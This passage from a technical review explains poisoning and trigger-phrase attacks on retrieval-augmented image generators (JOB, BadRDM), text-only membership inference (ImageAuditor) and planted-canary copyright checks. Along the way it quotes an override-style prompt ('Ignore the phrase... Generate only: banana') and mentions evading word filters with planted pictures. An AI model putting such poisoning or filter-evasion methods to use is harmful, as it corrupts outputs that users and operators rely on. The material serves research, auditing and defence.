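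The part that steers the answer is less likely to carry over to image generation, because it relies on a language model reading the evidence. A false caption can't affect a diffusion model that receives only picture embeddings, and such a model is unlikely to follow a sentence printed on a page. The clean-label attack might even produce the correct image. Its planted picture shows Buckingham Palace, but its optimised embedding has moved towards a query about the White House, so a generator that works from that embedding could draw the White House.

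Planted pictures that openly show the false content have a better chance. If the retriever returns a picture of Jennie in a white dress for a prompt about the Met Gala, a generator can copy the dress without reading any text. It can also copy one edited detail from a relevant photograph, if that detail survives the generator's encoder. In Ha and colleagues' tests, unoptimised pictures like the white-dress one ranked first for only 36.0% of questions, even in a small database. An attacker would therefore probably need either white-box access to a similar encoder or a subject with few genuine pictures.

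## Poisoned databases with optimised trigger phrases

An attacker can also leave the planted pictures unaltered and optimise the words that retrieve them. JOB (Jointly Optimized Backdoor) adds a few pictures of a target class, such as bananas, to the database, then searches for a short phrase that retrieves them when added to the end of any prompt. The search favours phrases that both retrieve the planted pictures and make the generator draw the target. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases*, which introduced JOB at CVPR 2026, calls it the first jointly optimised backdoor attack on black-box retrieval-augmented diffusion models.

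The paper combines the two goals because of a problem it calls knowledge conflict. Suppose a trigger makes the retriever return pictures of cats for the prompt "a dog on the grass". A generator that receives both the prompt's embedding and the pictures may still draw the dog. BadRDM trains the retriever without checking what the generator does with the results. JOB reduces the conflict by adding a phrase that moves the prompt's own embedding towards the target.

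### Planting the pictures

The attacker first generates pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.5 from the prompt "a photo of a [class]" and uses CLIP to score each picture against that prompt. The attacker then keeps the $k$ best matches, where $k$ is the number of pictures the system retrieves, and adds their CLIP embeddings to the database. Choosing the best matches gives typical examples of the class, much as BadRDM's entropy filter does.

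If the retriever returns $k$ pictures and the attacker has planted $k$, a successful trigger phrase can retrieve only planted pictures, leaving the generator with no genuine references. This only works if the attacker knows or guesses $k$.

### Searching for the phrase

A small neural network, the policy, writes the phrase one token at a time. It is an LSTM, a type of network that keeps a memory of the earlier items in a sequence, and it can choose only English tokens. Each choice depends on the tokens already written. If $c_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before $c_j$, a phrase $x$ made of the tokens $c_1$ to $c_m$ has the probability

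$$P(x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}P(c_j\mid c_{<j})$$

In the main experiments, $m$ is 5. Trying every phrase is infeasible because even a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{20}$ five-word phrases.

In each round, the policy samples a phrase. The attacker puts a random class into one of five templates, such as "a painting of a [class]", adds the phrase at the end and submits the prompt to the system. Because the class changes, the policy has to find phrases that work regardless of the rest of the prompt.

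*Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* defines three rewards. Let $q\oplus x$ be the prompt with the phrase added, $v_1,\dots,v_k$ the planted pictures and $y$ the generated image, with $f$ and $g$ again standing for CLIP's image and text encoders. The retrieval and generation rewards are

$$R_{\text{ret}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(g(q\oplus x),f(v_i)\big),\qquad R_{\text{gen}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(f(y),f(v_i)\big)$$

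The first is high when the prompt's embedding is close to the planted pictures, and the second when the generated image resembles them. The fluency reward uses GPT-2, an old and small language model, to estimate how natural the prompt sounds. If the prompt consists of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_L$, then

$$R_{\text{flu}}=N\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p_{\text{GPT-2}}(w_l\mid w_1,\dots,w_{l-1})\Big)$$

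where $N$ rescales the result. The fluency reward has a weight of 0.2, so it matters less than the other two. It steers the search away from strings of unrelated words, which a person or a filter would notice.

As with hubs, the average in $R_{\text{ret}}$ is proportional to the cosine similarity to a centre, here the centre of the few planted pictures. JOB moves many prompts towards this centre, whereas a hub is a single picture moved towards the centre of many prompts.

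The retrieval reward measures similarity, not rank. If the planted pictures all score 0.30 and at least four genuine ones score 0.31, the retriever returns none of the planted ones, but the reward is almost as high as if it had returned them. The generated image is the only signal in the search that reflects what the retriever returned, and it does so indirectly.

The policy then updates its weights to reduce

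$$\mathcal{L}=-R\,\ln P(x)$$

where $R$ is the combined reward. This is the REINFORCE method from reinforcement learning. It needs only the value of the reward, so the attacker doesn't have to compute gradients through the retriever or the generator. For a simplified policy that gives each whole phrase its own adjustable score $\theta_x$ and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the average update to a score is proportional to

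$$P(x)\,\big(R_x-\bar R\big)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward over all phrases. Suppose there are only two phrases, equally likely, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so the first phrase's score rises in proportion to $0.5\times0.2=0.1$ and the second's falls by the same amount. The LSTM shares its weights between phrases, so a success with one phrase about stripes can also make similar phrases more likely.

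### How black-box is the attack?

JOB doesn't need the victim's weights, but the attacker must be able to add items to the database, submit prompts and see the resulting images. The attacker also needs an encoder close to the victim's, because the retrieval reward and the planted embeddings both come from CLIP.

The system under attack, the generator of Blattmann and colleagues, also searches with CLIP, so, as with ImageAuditor, little besides the generator is hidden from the attacker. Testing the attack with unrelated encoders for attacker and victim would show how much it depends on a shared encoder. The hub experiments suggest that this dependence could be strong.

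The search also leaves traces. The planted pictures must already be in the database while the policy learns, and computing the generation reward requires at least one new image per round. At 1,000 rounds per target, 15 targets require at least 15,000 images. An operator who looked at the logs would see one customer adding odd descriptive phrases to hundreds of short prompts.

### Targets and test prompts

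The database contained 50,000 pictures from OpenImages, and the system retrieved four per prompt. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* chose 15 ImageNet classes as targets, including banana, koala, volcano and television, and planted four pictures for each. The 60 planted pictures make up 0.12% of the database, although the paper states under 0.1%. The error hardly matters, because each phrase relies on only four pictures, or 0.008% of the database. That share is still 400 times the share in BadRDM's text-to-image test, which added four pictures to 20 million.

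The search used 100 training classes, and the tests used 40 others with five templates each, giving 200 test prompts per target. Almost all the training classes are animals, while about half the test classes are vehicles, furniture and other objects, so the phrases had to work on subjects quite different from those used in the search.

The paper describes the test classes as "strictly non-overlapping" with the other classes, but "porcupine" is in both the training and test lists. One shared class out of 40 can change an average by at most 2.5 percentage points. "Killer whale", "jaguar" and "Great Dane" also appear twice in the test list, leaving 37 distinct classes. Tiger, zebra and chameleon are both training classes and targets. This doesn't leak any test prompts, but when a training prompt is already for a tiger, the policy can't learn much about which words lead to one.

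A bigger limitation is that the test prompts use the same five templates as the training prompts. The test prompts are also very short. "A photo of a jeep" has five words, so a five-word trigger makes up half of the final prompt. Added to a detailed 40-word prompt, the same trigger would make up a ninth of the result and would probably move the embedding much less.

### Results against other backdoors

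The paper compares JOB with nine other attacks, five of which change a model's weights. *Rickrolling the Artist* retrains the CLIP text encoder, BadT2I retrains the diffusion model on poisoned data, and Personalization uses a few pictures to bind a trigger to a particular object. EvilEdit alters the weights that connect text to the generator, and BadRDM retrains the retriever and plants pictures.

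The other four come from research on language models. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of tokens, and AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. Corpus Poisoning Attack (CPA) uses gradients to write passages that rank highly for many queries. BadChain inserts a false reasoning step into worked examples. CPA and BadChain need heavy adaptation because CPA normally optimises the stored item instead of the query, and this image generator doesn't reason through worked examples.

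The text-to-image test used 20 captions from MS-COCO as targets. The table gives success rates in per cent with PLMS and DDIM, two procedures for calculating the denoising steps.

| Attack | Retrieval, PLMS | Generation, PLMS | Retrieval, DDIM | Generation, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 17.82 | 27.45 | 18.73 | 28.12 |
| BadT2I | 9.86 | 13.74 | 13.41 | 19.08 |
| Personalization | 15.12 | 21.62 | 20.94 | 26.13 |
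| EvilEdit | 24.33 | 34.18 | 27.91 | 33.87 |
| BadRDM | 70.08 | 38.15 | 70.47 | 40.35 |
| GCG | 58.24 | 30.47 | 60.38 | 32.92 |
| AutoDAN | 64.08 | 46.90 | 66.30 | 49.42 |
| CPA | 69.41 | 43.33 | 72.68 | 49.73 |
| BadChain | 68.87 | 46.75 | 71.92 | 46.63 |
| JOB | 74.23 | 52.61 | 78.14 | 57.43 |

JOB had the highest rates throughout, but its lead over the best adapted attack was modest. Its generation rate was 5.7 points higher than AutoDAN's with PLMS and 7.7 points higher than CPA's with DDIM. The class-conditional results were similar. JOB retrieved its planted pictures for 76.54% of prompts with PLMS and 80.94% with DDIM, with generation rates of 54.13% and 59.78%. BadRDM's retrieval rates were 70.51% and 75.36%, but its generation rates were only 36.52% and 39.92%.

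These figures also suggest how much the results vary by chance. Retrieval finishes before denoising starts, so the same retriever and trigger should achieve the same retrieval rate with either procedure. JOB's rate could differ because its search learns from the generated images. BadRDM's training doesn't involve the generator, yet its class-conditional retrieval rate is almost five points higher with DDIM. If separate runs can differ by that much, JOB's retrieval lead of 4.9 points over CPA with PLMS and 5.6 points over BadRDM with DDIM isn't strong evidence that it retrieves better. Its lead of 18 to 20 points over BadRDM in generation is far too large for chance variation of this size to explain.

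The scores on clean prompts appear similarly noisy. JOB, GCG and AutoDAN search for triggers without changing any weights, so prompts without a trigger should produce nearly the same images under all three. But in the text-to-image test with PLMS, their FIDs were 17.68, 19.76 and 20.72, compared with 16.20 without an attack. A few dozen planted pictures among 50,000 are unlikely to cause such differences. JOB's better FID is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its triggers.

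BadT2I and EvilEdit alter the generator but not the retriever. An ordinary retriever should seldom return four particular pictures out of 50,000 for unrelated prompts, yet these two attacks had retrieval rates of 10% to 28%. Their triggers may have happened to resemble the targets, or the scoring may have been lenient. Either way, the retrieval rate for an unoptimised trigger may be well above zero, which makes JOB's 74% to 78% somewhat less impressive.

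### From retrieval to generation

JOB retrieved its pictures much more often than it produced the target. How often a triggered prompt produced the target depends on what the generation rate measures. The paper appears to count generation success only among prompts for which retrieval succeeded. If so, the two rates have to be multiplied. With PLMS, retrieval and generation both succeeded for

$$0.7423\times0.5261\approx0.39$$

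of the text-to-image prompts, or 39%. With DDIM the share was 45%, and for BadRDM the shares were 27% and 28%. Prompts that produced the target without retrieving the planted pictures would come on top of these.

If the generation rate covers all prompts, as in most of the work described earlier, the figures for JOB are better. Assuming that the target never appears when retrieval fails, the chance of drawing it after a successful retrieval is

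$$g_{\text{hit}}=\frac{0.5261}{0.7423}\approx0.71$$

with PLMS and 0.73 with DDIM, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for BadRDM. JOB makes better use of the retrieved pictures than BadRDM on both readings, but even on the more favourable one more than a quarter of its successful retrievals don't lead to the target.

The choice also affects how fair the comparison is. EvilEdit makes the generator itself draw the target and doesn't need the planted pictures. Counting only the cases where the retriever returns those pictures would leave out most of EvilEdit's successes.

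### Why BadRDM scores so much lower than in its own paper

Fang and colleagues reported generation success rates of 90.9% for classes and 96.4% for sentences, compared with 37% to 40% here. Differences between the experiments could explain much of this gap, so both results could be right.

Database size is one likely cause. BadRDM relies partly on genuine pictures of the target, and a database of 50,000 pictures contains far fewer of them than one of 20 million, so the other retrieved pictures would support the target less. Fang and colleagues also used simple sentences such as "A tiger in the forest", while MS-COCO captions often describe several objects and so are harder to reproduce.

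The handling of the prompt could matter even more. In Fang and colleagues' system, the generator also receives the prompt's embedding from the backdoored encoder, so a triggered prompt is encoded as a request for the target and conflicts little with the retrieved pictures. If the comparison used the backdoored encoder only for the search and a clean encoder for the generator, the prompt's embedding would still contain the user's subject and conflict with the retrieved pictures. Retrieval success would then be high and generation success low, as in the table. But the conflict must be avoidable in BadRDM, because the attack succeeded on 95.5% of text-to-image prompts with a generator that received only retrieved pictures.

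The reproduction also seems to have trained the retriever less well. Fang and colleagues found that FID on clean prompts improved slightly after the attack. In the reproduction, BadRDM lowered accuracy on clean text-to-image prompts from 65.90% to 53.12% with PLMS and raised FID from 16.20 to 18.82, so the encoder probably didn't benefit as much from the benign loss.

The comparison is therefore a fair test of both attacks in one system, but it doesn't show that BadRDM generally fails at the generation stage. The attacks also differ in that BadRDM requires the victim to install a malicious retriever, while JOB requires the victim to accept pictures into a database.

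### Neighbours, phrase length and fluency

The paper varied one setting at a time, using the DDIM version of the generator. It tried retrieving between 2 and 32 pictures, and of the values tried, JOB worked best with four, the same as the number of planted pictures. When more are retrieved, genuine pictures dilute the effect. BadRDM avoids this by also attracting genuine pictures of the target. An operator could therefore weaken JOB by retrieving more pictures, until the attacker plants more.

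Five-word phrases did better than phrases of three, four, six, seven or eight words. According to the paper, short phrases don't describe the target well enough and long ones add irrelevant content. However, a perfect search over six-word phrases should do about as well as one over five-word phrases, since it could add a harmless word to the best five-word phrase. The decline beyond five words more likely occurs because a much larger set of phrases is harder to search in 1,000 rounds, so a longer search might favour longer triggers.

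A fluency weight of 0.2 worked best, beating even a weight of zero on retrieval and generation. This is surprising, because with a weight of zero the search optimises only for those two goals. Fluency may help by keeping the policy to sensible phrases, which are common in CLIP's training data and have more predictable embeddings. The difference could also be noise.

### How much do the words do alone?

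The phrases that JOB finds describe their targets:

| Target | Optimised phrase |
|---|---|
| Tiger | with vivid orange black stripes |
| Volcano | centered by a glowing mountain |
| Coral reef | depicting a colorful tropical seascape |
| Banana | with a casually yellow treat |
| Zebra | under harsh sunlight revealing patterns |
| Black bear | near deep huge furry forest |

The prompt "a painting of a kit fox centered by a glowing mountain" could lead a generator to draw something like a volcano even if it retrieves nothing. The generator in these tests receives the prompt's embedding alongside the retrieved pictures, and Blattmann and colleagues found that using this embedding alone gave the best results on unusual prompts. The generation reward makes the problem worse because it rewards any wording that produces the target, whether or not the planted pictures contribute.

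The contribution of the poisoning is the difference

$$P(\text{target}\mid\text{phrase, planted})-P(\text{target}\mid\text{phrase, not planted})$$

For JOB, the paper reports results only with the poisoned database, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the trigger phrase alone. If, hypothetically, the phrase alone produced the target for 30% of prompts, the planted pictures would account for only about 23 of the 53 points in the text-to-image test with PLMS. Running the same triggers on the clean database would easily settle the question.

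*Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* tests two simpler triggers, with 16 planted pictures of bananas and 16 retrieved pictures. Given "A photo of desk banana", the system did not retrieve the planted pictures or draw a banana. An instruction written by GPT-5, "Ignore the phrase: a photo of desk. Generate only: banana", also failed. Given "a photo of desk with a casually yellow treat", the system retrieved all the planted pictures and drew a banana.

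Each of these tests is a single example, and the result is strange. The attacker had picked the planted pictures because they matched "a photo of a banana", so the word "banana" should bring a prompt closer to them than "a casually yellow treat" does. The paper attributes this to the attacker's ignorance of the retriever and of the genuine pictures' embeddings, but the retriever and the genuine pictures were the same for all three prompts. Genuine photographs of bananas might have outranked the planted ones, but then the generator should still have drawn a banana. Testing the class name as a trigger on all 200 test prompts for each target would show whether JOB beats it.

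### Tests on Stability.ai and DALL·E 3

The paper also reports success against two commercial services. For Stability.ai, retrieval succeeded for 72.18% of prompts and generation for 49.61%. For OpenAI's DALL·E 3, the figures were 58.77% and 40.25%. In one example, the prompt "a photo of a jeep near deep huge furry forest" led DALL·E 3 to draw a black bear.

The researchers simulated a poisoned database, retrieved from it themselves and converted the retrieved embeddings into captions that the commercial services could take as input. They didn't plant anything in either company's systems, so the retrieval rates describe the researchers' own database. The generation rates show that a commercial generator often draws what a caption mentions, such as a bear, as it is designed to do.

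A developer who builds a retrieval system around such a service could still be vulnerable if the system turns pictures from an open database into text. The experiment reasonably models that arrangement, but it doesn't show that either service searches a database outsiders can edit. *Phantom*, by comparison, attacked a commercial product that does its own retrieval, Nvidia's Chat with RTX, and made it give biased opinions and reveal retrieved passages.

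### Who would add the phrase?

A user is unlikely to end a prompt with "near deep huge furry forest" by accident, so the attacker has to add the phrase, as with BadRDM's artificial triggers. But an attacker with that much control over the prompt could replace "a jeep" with "a black bear" without planting pictures or running 1,000 rounds of search.

*Phantom* avoids this difficulty by starting from a name that users already type and optimising the planted document to match it. JOB fixes the planted pictures and optimises the phrase instead, so the phrase has no connection with what people write. A variant could restrict the phrase to popular prompt endings, such as those about lighting or camera lenses. Users would then supply the triggers themselves, but the attack would succeed less often.

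JOB would have a clearer advantage with a target that words can't easily produce, such as a new product or a private person absent from the generator's training data. The planted pictures would then supply information that the prompt can't. All 15 targets in the class-conditional test are common things that an ordinary generator can draw on request, so the experiments don't cover the case where poisoning would be most useful.

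The attacker and the user could also be the same person. Someone trying to get past a filter on forbidden words could plant forbidden pictures and retrieve them with harmless words. ImageAuditor uses a related token search, and the person who writes its query also wants the picture. For JOB, this use is a guess, because none of the targets is a forbidden subject and a filter on the output might catch the image anyway.

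The paper tests no defences. Comparing the retriever with a trusted copy could expose BadRDM but not JOB, which leaves the retriever unchanged. A filter for garbled text would probably miss "with vivid orange black stripes", although it might flag "near deep huge furry forest". Checking where new pictures come from seems more promising, since the attack can't retrieve pictures that the operator never accepted. However, if the generator draws the target mainly because of the phrase, removing the pictures won't stop it.

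## Text queries that force a chosen image to be retrieved

ImageAuditor changes only the wording of the query, not the database or the retriever, whereas JOB needs both planted pictures and a trigger phrase. Zhang and colleagues designed ImageAuditor for artists and other copyright holders who want to know whether a generator's hidden database contains their work. The auditor writes a text query that should retrieve a particular picture if the database contains it, then checks whether the output resembles that picture. This is a form of membership inference, which tests whether a hidden collection contains a given item. Pictures in the database are called members, and all others are non-members.

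ImageAuditor's novelty is that it needs only text. It is presented as the first membership inference attack on image-based RAG, but Yang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *MrM*, had already attacked systems that accept a photograph with a question. They black out one object in the photograph, submit the rest and count how many tries the system needs to name the missing object. A system that has retrieved the original should need fewer tries. The attack in *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?* (2026) also submits the picture. Neither of these earlier methods works on a generator that accepts only text.

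### A caption and eight tokens

Each query starts with a caption of the picture, written by a vision-language model (Qwen-VL), and ends with eight optimised tokens. The caption leads the generator to draw a similar scene. The query needs the tokens because a caption such as "A woman walking a dog on a beach" may fit hundreds of stored photographs, and the system in the main test retrieves only one.

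Let $v$ be the picture, $c$ its caption, $x$ the eight tokens and $u_1,\dots,u_m$ a set of other pictures from the same domain, called shadow pictures. With $f$ and $g$ again standing for the image and text encoders, the search maximises a contrastive reward:

$$R(x)=\cos\big(g(c\oplus x),f(v)\big)-\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g(c\oplus x),f(u_j)\big)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the chosen picture. The second subtracts the average similarity to the shadow pictures, weighted by $\alpha$. If $\alpha=1$, the reward is the average margin by which the chosen picture beats a shadow picture. For example, a query that scores 0.42 on the chosen picture and averages 0.30 on the shadow pictures has a reward of 0.12. A query that scores 0.40 and 0.20 is less similar to the chosen picture, but its reward is 0.20 and it is more likely to retrieve that picture.

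JOB's retrieval reward has no such subtraction, so it also rises when a phrase moves the prompt closer to pictures in general. ImageAuditor's reward predicts rank better, but still imperfectly, because retrieval depends on the closest competitor in the database. For a given query, the chosen picture can score higher than all 32 shadow pictures used in the tests and still rank below a near-duplicate of itself.

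### How the search updates its guesses

The search method, Reward-Guided Policy Optimization (RGPO), keeps a separate probability distribution over the vocabulary for each of the eight positions. All tokens start out equally likely. Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of eight-token strings from the current distributions.
2. Add each string to the caption and compute its reward.
3. Keep the best fifth and give each kept string $i$ a weight $a_i$ proportional to $\exp(R_i/\tau)$, scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
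4. Make the tokens in the kept strings more likely at the positions where they occurred.

For token $w$ at position $l$, the last step is

$$\pi_{t+1,l}(w)=(1-\beta)\,\pi_{t,l}(w)+\beta\sum_i a_i\,\mathbf 1\{x^{(i)}_l=w\}$$

where $\pi_{t,l}(w)$ is the token's probability in round $t$, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if string $i$ has that token at that position and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\tau$ to 1.

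Suppose the two strings kept from a batch of ten have rewards of 0.30 and 0.20. Their weights are then 0.525 and 0.475. If "gondola" is the third token of only the better string, and its probability in that position was 0.001, its new probability there is $0.5\times0.001+0.5\times0.525\approx0.26$. The two weights are nearly equal because the rewards differ by so little compared with $\tau$, so most of the selection comes from discarding the other eight strings.

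The attack runs this loop for 20 rounds on image generators. The loop needs only the encoder's output, and it closely resembles the search that Chang and colleagues used to plant text. Unlike JOB's policy, RGPO chooses each token independently of the others in the string. Its reward also has no fluency term, so the tokens may read as nonsense. A filter for garbled text might catch them, but the ImageAuditor experiments don't include one.

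### Why additivity matters

The paper proves that RGPO finds a string whose reward is within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of rounds has to grow with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and the number of strings per round with $\log(1/\delta)$. The proof assumes that the reward is additive:

$$R(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{8}h_l(x_l)$$

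Here $h_l(x_l)$ is the contribution of the token at position $l$, which doesn't depend on the other tokens. Under this assumption, the search can find the best token for each position separately. If the good tokens at a position beat the rest by at least $\Delta$, each round multiplies their odds by at least $e^{\Delta/\tau}$.

Real text encoders process words in context. "Dog" contributes something different after "hot" than after "wet", so the best token for one position depends on its neighbours. The search can therefore settle on a string that no single replacement improves, even though a completely different string would do better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results of gradient-based attacks to the same kind of local optimum.

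They acknowledge that the reward is not additive overall but argue that it is approximately additive for small changes around the current distributions. The guarantee therefore applies to this approximation. They consider the retrieval rates of 90% or more consistent with a close approximation. But a search can also work well without one, so the rates don't confirm the assumption.

The theorem also guarantees little for a search of only 20 rounds. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau=1$ and a hypothetical gap of 0.05, the bound guarantees that good tokens dominate every position only after about 270 rounds. The proof also assumes the exact average update, whereas the real search estimates it from a limited batch. With $\beta=1$, the case the proof covers, a good token missing from the first batch would drop to zero probability and never return. The evidence that the attack works therefore comes from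 the experiments rather than the theorem.

### Separating retrieval from copying

The auditor scores each output by its similarity to the chosen picture. Let $S$ be this score and $\rho$ the chance that the query retrieves the picture if the database contains it. A member's score depends on whether retrieval hits or misses, so it splits in the same way as the earlier formula for generation success:

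$$P(S\le a\mid\text{member})=\rho\,P(S\le a\mid\text{hit})+(1-\rho)\,P(S\le a\mid\text{miss})$$

A system can't retrieve a picture it doesn't have, so every query about a non-member is a miss:

$$P(S\le a\mid\text{non-member})=P(S\le a\mid\text{miss})$$

Zhang and colleagues call this the mixture identity. Taking averages and subtracting shows how far apart members and non-members are:

$$\mathbb E[S\mid\text{member}]-\mathbb E[S\mid\text{non-member}]=\rho\,\big(\mu_{\text{hit}}-\mu_{\text{miss}}\big)$$

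where $\mu_{\text{hit}}$ and $\mu_{\text{miss}}$ are the average scores after a hit and a miss. In the examples from WikiArt, a collection of paintings, outputs scored about 0.85 for a member and about 0.69 for a non-member. If these were the averages, a retrieval rate of 93% would give members an average of 0.84, which is 0.15 above non-members. At a rate of 33%, members would average 0.74, only 0.05 above.

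The identity assumes that misses have the same scores for members and non-members. This may not be quite true, because a member is missed only when another stored picture matches the query better, and that picture may resemble the chosen one more than the pictures retrieved for non-members do.

The main measure of the attack is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the decision threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The mixture identity splits it in the same way:

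$$\text{AUROC}=\rho A+\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

where $A$ is the chance that a score after a hit beats a score after a miss. The last term is there because a missed member does no better than chance against a non-member.

### Results with 259,057 pictures

The text-to-image test used a database of 259,057 pictures from six datasets, with a large CLIP model as the retriever. The generator, SDXL with IP-Adapter, received one retrieved picture. The auditor could send four queries per picture, pairing each of two captions with two token strings. A clustering step then split the four scores into a high and a low group and used only the high group, so that failed retrievals would not dilute the result.

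Besides a plain caption, the comparison includes BadRAG, a gradient-based attack on text retrieval that the paper adapted to pictures.

| | MSCOCO | WikiArt | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval success, plain caption | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Retrieval success, adapted BadRAG | 70% | 48% | 54% |
| Retrieval success, ImageAuditor | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| AUROC, plain caption | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
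| AUROC, adapted BadRAG | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| AUROC, ImageAuditor | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Solving the AUROC formula for $A$ gives 0.93, 0.90 and 0.94 for ImageAuditor, and 0.92, 0.89 and 0.90 for the plain caption. These estimates are rough because the reported AUROCs combine several queries, but they suggest that the outputs are about equally revealing once either method retrieves the picture, and that nearly all of ImageAuditor's advantage comes from retrieving it more often.

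The attack works less well as evidence against a particular company. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of non-members, ImageAuditor detected 55% of members on MSCOCO, 49% on WikiArt and 65% on Stanford Dogs. If an agency checked 10,000 pictures, of which 100 were in the database, then at the MSCOCO rate it would flag 55 pictures correctly and 495 wrongly, so nine out of ten flags would be false. Zhang and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold and treat the results as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

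When the auditor had to use a weaker substitute for the system's own encoder, AUROC fell to about 0.75. Part of the drop comes from scoring the outputs with a weaker model. With token strings optimised on a smaller CLIP model, AUROC on MSCOCO was 0.78 when another substitute scored the outputs and 0.82 when the target's own encoder did. Since $A$ can't exceed 1, an AUROC of 0.75 still implies that retrieval succeeded for at least half the members. However, the substitutes were all related to CLIP, like the target, and the hub experiments found almost no transfer between unrelated encoders.

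Question answering is a stricter test of the eight tokens. The query begins with an instruction to describe each retrieved image. This instruction contains no information about the target picture, so retrieval depends entirely on the tokens, and the search takes 80 rounds instead of 20. With two retrieved pictures, AUROC was 0.85 on MMQA and 0.82 on MSCOCO. By the same reasoning as before, retrieval must have succeeded for at least 70% of members on MMQA and 64% on MSCOCO. The gradient-based attacks scored between 0.49 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

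### How closely generators copy their references

ImageAuditor works on image generators only because they tend to copy the images they retrieve. The outputs reproduced the composition, colours and architectural details of a painting of a Venetian palace that was in the database. For a painting of figures in a garden, which was not in the database, the outputs showed a similar subject arranged and lit differently.

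The reference picture alone accounts for most of the output's resemblance to it, even though the caption also describes the picture. When Zhang and colleagues gave the generator the reference with an empty prompt, the output's CLIP similarity to the reference was 0.815, compared with 0.833 with the caption. Copying also depends on how strongly the system weights the reference. The main test used an IP-Adapter weight of 0.6, and AUROC stayed above 0.80 for weights of 0.5 or more. Conceptrol, an alternative to IP-Adapter that copies less closely, gave the weakest results, although AUROC was still above 0.80.

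Lebensold, Sanjabi and colleagues (2024) showed in *DP-RDM* that the generator of Blattmann and colleagues can copy images even though it receives only embeddings. They built a database from blank images and one picture of the Eiffel Tower with a visible watermark from the stock-photo agency Shutterstock. The watermark appeared in the generated images even when the system retrieved six pictures. This was a worst case, because the other five pictures were blank and had no content to displace the tower. But the result shows that an embedding can carry enough detail for a generator to reproduce a visible mark.

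To limit copying, Lebensold and colleagues replace the separate embeddings of the retrieved images with their average plus random noise. All embeddings have length 1, so exchanging one of $k$ retrieved images can move the average by at most $2/k$. The generator they trained used 18 retrieved images in the published examples, so one exchange could move the average by at most about 0.11, and the added noise hides that shift.

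### Pictures that owners plant on purpose

An owner who prepares before publishing a collection doesn't need to optimise a query for each picture. In *ImageSentinel* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the owner adds a few artificial pictures to the collection, each showing a random six-letter key such as "VasWiW". To make each one, GPT-4o describes one of the owner's pictures, then draws a new one in the same style that includes the key, for example on a sign. To check a suspicious generator, the owner asks it for an image showing the key and uses the image encoder DINO to compare the output with the planted picture. A high average similarity over several keys suggests that the generator uses the collection.

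In a database of 10,000 pictures, asking for the key retrieved the target picture first 69.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a description of the picture. The target was among the first five results more often with the description (83.7%) than with the key (74.6%). Keys also have an advantage in systems like ImageRAG, which retrieve nothing if the first draft already matches the prompt. A generator can't draw a picture for a key it has never seen, so keys always triggered retrieval. Descriptions triggered it 21.3% of the time with SDXL and 39.0% with OmniGen.

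Using several keys makes up for failed retrievals. If each key works independently 69.7% of the time, the chance that all of them fail is just under 3% with three keys and less than one in 100,000 with ten. The measured AUROC follows the same pattern:

| Generator | 3 queries | 10 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.974 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OmniGen | 0.873 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

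Database size had a modest effect. With SigLIP as the retriever, first-place retrieval fell from 76.3% with 10,000 pictures to 65.6% with 100,000, and ten queries still gave an AUROC of 0.999. Invisible watermarks in the owner's pictures did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 even with up to 20 queries. Generators seem to copy a picture's visible content but lose faint patterns in its pixels.

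A dishonest operator can remove the keys by detecting text in every picture and painting over it. This cut the AUROC with five queries from 0.99 to 0.62 and barely affected the quality of ordinary images. With 100 queries, the AUROC was still 0.98. Painting over text would also remove useful text, such as brand names on products.

*Safeguarding Multimodal Knowledge Copyright in the RAG-as-a-Service Environment* (Chen, Lou and Wang, 2025) introduces AQUA, a method for systems that answer questions. Some of its planted pictures show an invented acronym with its full name, such as UGP for "Unicorn Grammar Parser". Others show an odd scene, such as a dog reading a book with an apple on its head. The owner then asks what UGP stands for, or which fruit is on the dog's head, and checks whether the answer contains the expected words.

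Chen and colleagues tested AQUA on 58,075 pictures from MMQA and 389,749 from WebQA, with CLIP retrieving five pictures per question. The acronym pictures ranked 1.03 on average on MMQA and 1.05 on WebQA, so they almost always came first. The odd scenes ranked 1.29 and 1.85 on average. When retrieval succeeded, four answering models gave the full name of the acronym 75% to 99.6% of the time and the right answer about the scene 68% to 98% of the time. Both kinds of picture produced a statistically significant result within 30 queries, while pictures with optimised, invisible changes needed more than 200.

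The acronym questions are the safer choice because a model is less likely to guess the answers. With a clean MMQA database, the model LLaVA-NeXT gave the expected answer to about 1% of the acronym questions but 20% of the scene questions. One scene question is about which bird, known for balancing on one leg, is watching a garden gnome, and a model can answer "flamingo" without any picture.

A vision-language model prompted to look for planted pictures found none of either kind and wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of ordinary ones. A stricter filter found some of the planted pictures but also removed many ordinary ones.

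### Who receives the chosen picture?

ImageAuditor shows that a text query can retrieve a chosen image from more than 250,000 stored ones, and that the generator will often copy it. But the query affects only the results of the person who wrote it.

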